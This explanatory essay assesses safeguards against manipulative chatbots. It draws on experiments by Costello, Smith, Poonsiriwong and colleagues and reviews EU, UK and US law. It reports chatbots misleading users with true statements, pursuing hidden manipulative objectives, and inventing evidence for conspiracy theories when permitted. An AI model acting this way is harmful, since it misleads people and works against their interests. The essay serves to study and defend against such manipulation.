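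Accuracy did not fully protect people, since belief still rose by almost 5 points. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or pairing facts that together suggest a false conclusion, and checking each claim would not reveal the problem. For example, it could truthfully tell a user that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and that officials have refused to release certain files.

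An operator who profits from misleading customers will not put the instruction in the system prompt, so the model's developer would have to build it into the model. This seems possible. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The other three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

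Correcting false claims afterwards is another universal safeguard. In the first experiment, people whom the chatbot had misled talked to a second chatbot, which told them about the deception and rebutted the false claims. Their belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and covered each false claim. An ordinary user who closes the window after the first conversation would get no such correction.

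Costello and colleagues also estimated how much a person's belief would differ depending on whether they heard the case for a theory or the case against it. The gap was 39 points for the most movable quarter of participants and 17.5 for the least movable. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Age and politics made no reliable difference.

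This result can support either uniform or targeted safeguards. The least susceptible people still moved a good deal, so a safeguard limited to the most susceptible would leave many others exposed. But the most susceptible moved more than twice as far, which suggests that they may bear more of the remaining risk if everyone gets the same safeguard. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the instruction to be accurate helps both groups equally.

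### Warning users during the conversation

A company or an independent tool could also warn users when a reply looks manipulative. Smith and colleagues tested an interface that did this. Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's hidden objective without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, which is the 78% reduction described earlier.

This was close to an ideal case, because the interface used the manipulative chatbot's own plan for each reply, whereas a real tool would have only the text. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance.

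Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that relied on text. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic at ten set points. At one point, it called one hotel "a boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence. Some participants read a briefing on such tactics beforehand. Others saw an animated dog that barked and showed a warning whenever the tool detected a tactic. Each group had 30 people.

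| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged by the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically reliable difference. Half of the people with no protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this warning. Groups of 30 are too small to rule out that the other methods also helped somewhat. The two kinds of live warning didn't differ reliably, so it is too early to conclude that making people write a reply spoils the benefit.

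People resisted the suggestions without seeming to notice more manipulation. Across all groups, 80% never flagged a manipulative message. This is partly a weakness of the measure, because people who had just seen a warning about a message had little reason to flag it themselves. But although the tool had shown these people about 13 warnings each, they afterwards rated manipulation as no more common than people without protection did.

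One explanation is that the warnings made people more hesitant in general. Almost a third of the warnings appeared where the researchers had planned no manipulation. If users also turned down more good suggestions, the benefit would be smaller than it looks. The trial by Smith and colleagues can't settle this either, because everyone in it talked to a manipulative chatbot. A better test would give some people an honest chatbot and a tool that occasionally raises false alarms.

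People can recognise manipulation and still be swayed by it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who realised that a shopping assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. In another experiment, "Sponsored" labels did not reliably reduce the effect of the promotion. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, users who challenged the chatbot's motives more often were not reliably less swayed toward its objective, but those who went along with it more often moved further toward that objective (a correlation of 0.28).

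Warnings may also help some people less than others. In the trial with the barking dog, people who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more messages but followed as many manipulative suggestions as others did. People who trusted AI more followed more of these suggestions. The researchers measured both characteristics after the conversation, so the conversation could have influenced the answers. On this evidence, a tool that interrupts a decision at the right moment seems more promising than one that trains people to recognise tactics.

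### When some people need more

Rules requiring chatbots to be honest don't meet every user's needs. A manic user who asks for help spending their savings may need a slower, more cautious chatbot, even if everything it writes is true. A user with an intellectual disability may need shorter explanations and more chances to ask questions. A child in danger may need an adult to step in.

Giving everyone the extra protection meant for vulnerable users would burden people who don't need it. This objection applies mainly to rules that restrict the user, such as a time limit or a refusal to discuss doses of medicine. Adults could reasonably call such rules paternalistic, and a nurse who needs to know a dose would have good reason to object. The objection is much weaker for rules about the chatbot's own conduct, such as a rule against lying, because they take nothing worthwhile away from users.

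Whether a restriction should apply to everyone depends on its cost and on how well a system can find the people it would help. Let *p* be the share of users who need the restriction, *b* the benefit to each of them and *c* the cost to each of the others. Suppose also that a detector has the sensitivity and specificity defined earlier. Applying the restriction to everyone does more good overall than applying it only to people the detector flags if:

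*b*/*c* > (1 − *p*) × specificity / (*p* × (1 − sensitivity))

The numerator is the share of users whom only the universal rule would burden, and the denominator is the share who need the restriction but whom the detector would miss. For the crisis detector in the earlier example, with one case in 300, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the ratio is about 2,960. A universal restriction would be better only if it helped each vulnerable person about 3,000 times as much as it burdened each of the others.

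With the more favourable field estimate, a screening test for suggestibility would catch 42% of susceptible users and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 5% of users are susceptible, extending a safeguard from flagged users to everyone would add only about 29 non-susceptible users for each additional susceptible user covered. The case for universal protection is therefore strongest when a measure places little burden on users and the people who need it are hard to find, while differentiated protection is best justified for burdensome measures that respond to something a system can detect well.

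The formula leaves out the harm of being labelled vulnerable, which should count against safeguards that differ by vulnerability. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder, who has been well for years, asks a chatbot about buying a flat and keeps getting suggestions to talk to her doctor. The chatbot is treating her as less able to manage her own affairs than other users.

Differentiated safeguards also tend to favour people whose difficulties are easy to see. In the Home Office figures, officers recorded 12% of women as vulnerable but 9% of men, and 14% of people aged 18 to 20 but 8% of those in their thirties and forties. The figures don't show how much of each gap comes from real differences in vulnerability and how much from officers' expectations. A chatbot's detector could similarly miss people whose difficulties are less visible or who don't fit its expectations.

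Safeguards designed for vulnerable people aren't automatically better than ordinary ones. Kassin and colleagues report that American police warnings written for young suspects are sometimes longer and more complicated than the ordinary ones. In a study of 293 such warnings, 86% explicitly asked the young person to give up the rights to silence and a lawyer, and very few asked whether they wanted to use those rights.

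Some extra protection can depend on the situation instead of the person. A bank's chatbot could ask every customer to wait an hour before sending a large sum to a new recipient. A lonely customer caught in a romance scam would benefit most, but the bank would not need to know that they were lonely. The rule would inconvenience some customers, such as people buying a car, but far fewer than a delay on every payment would.

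### Letting users choose

A company could also let users decide how much protection they want. Someone who knows they buy things impulsively when upset could tell a shopping chatbot not to recommend anything after midnight. This respects the user's judgement, and the company doesn't have to guess who is vulnerable. It can also help with temporary vulnerability, since people can make the choice while they are well.

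However, the people most at risk may not choose protection. In the mock-crime experiment described earlier, most innocent people gave up their legal rights because they thought they had nothing to hide. Users who trust a chatbot completely could similarly see no point in a setting that protects them from it.

People may also wrongly believe that the other party is acting in their interests. Kassin and colleagues cite a survey of detained young people in which 39% thought the police were looking out for their best interests. A teenager who believes the same of a companion chatbot is unlikely to search its settings for protection against it.

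People may not use optional protection that takes effort, even when it is in front of them. Smith and colleagues first tested their interface on 12 people, with a detailed panel about the chatbot's tactics beside the conversation. The participants rarely used it, and several found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to short labels inside the conversation. The final version showed everyone one compulsory notice and made the detailed explanations optional.

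Companies could reduce these problems by turning protection on for everyone and letting adults turn it off. But a setting that the impulsive shopper can cancel in two seconds does little to help them keep a promise to themselves. A 24-hour delay before relaxing any protection would help. The delay is mildly paternalistic, but it enforces the user's own decision rather than the company's opinion of them.

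Letting users choose their safeguards can't replace a minimum standard. A company that offered "honest mode" as an option would leave everyone who overlooked it to be misled. Choice works better for measures that some reasonable people would welcome and others would find intolerable, such as reminders to take a break, limits on emotional language or a friend to contact in an emergency.

### What current law covers

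The European Union's AI Act contains both rules that protect everyone and rules specific to vulnerable people. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort anyone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Both bans have applied since February 2025.

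The list in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act omits suggestibility and most temporary states. The Act's definition of disability requires a long-term impairment, so a week of insomnia or panic would probably not count, though it can make a person easier to influence. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also place loneliness outside the list because anyone may experience it, but a system that exploits loneliness could still violate the general ban on manipulation.

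Both bans also require significant harm. In the example of the chatbot that used an airline customer's tight finances to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund, the customer's economic situation might qualify for protection, but a $270 loss might not count as significant. Both bans have the advantage of covering a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a regulator could test a chatbot with simulated customers without first proving that the operator knew which real ones were vulnerable.

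Consumer law comes closer to recognising suggestibility. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally judges a sales practice by its likely effect on an average consumer. The standard becomes the average member of a particular group if the trader could foresee that the practice would distort only that group's decisions. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 also mentions people's circumstances, which could include bereavement or a sudden loss of income.

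Consumer law that protects vulnerable groups is harder to apply when a chatbot adapts to each customer. Credulous people are not a clearly identifiable group the way children are, and a chatbot may find one person's weakness in the middle of a conversation. Consumer law also applies only to commercial practices, so it would do little about a companion chatbot that confirmed a user's delusion without trying to sell anything.

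American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and minors. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. For users of all ages, it must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

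New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind all users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. Like California's law, it also requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

California's extra duties depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor. A company that never checks ages may know of very few minors, so a 15-year-old who registers as an adult might get no reminders. New York's rule covers that teenager without any age check, but it also gives adults a notice that most of them can ignore. Neither law requires a company to measure how easily a chatbot can influence someone.

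### What each safeguard needs to know

The table shows what information about the user each of the main safeguards requires, starting with those that require none. The more information a safeguard requires, the better a company's evidence that it works should be before the company collects that information.

| Safeguard | Who gets it | What the system must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
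| Ban on false claims | Everyone | Which claims are false | True statements can still mislead |
| Ban on pushing an operator's goal against the user's interests | Everyone | The operator's instructions and the user's request | Operators can hide their goals |
| Live warning about manipulation | Everyone | Whether a reply is manipulative | False alarms may discredit good advice |
| Correction of false claims | Everyone who was misled | What the chatbot told them | Users may have left |
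| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | Everyone | Length of the conversation | Easy to ignore |
| Delay before a large payment to a new recipient | Everyone making one | The amount and the recipient | Inconveniences honest buyers |
| Limits on sales or emotional language | Users who choose them | The user's preference | Those most at risk may not choose them |
| Message to a trusted contact | Users who name one | The contact's details and signs of serious danger | No help to people who named nobody |
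| Helpline details or a more cautious reply | Users who seem to be in crisis | The user's current state | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Rules for minors | Users under 18 | Age | False ages, and identity checks for adults |
| Simpler explanations for people with an intellectual disability | Users who ask for them or whom the system identifies | A request or a diagnosis | Stigma if the system guesses |
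| Stricter rules for suggestible users | Users with high scores | A lasting trait | Weak tests, and a list of easy targets |
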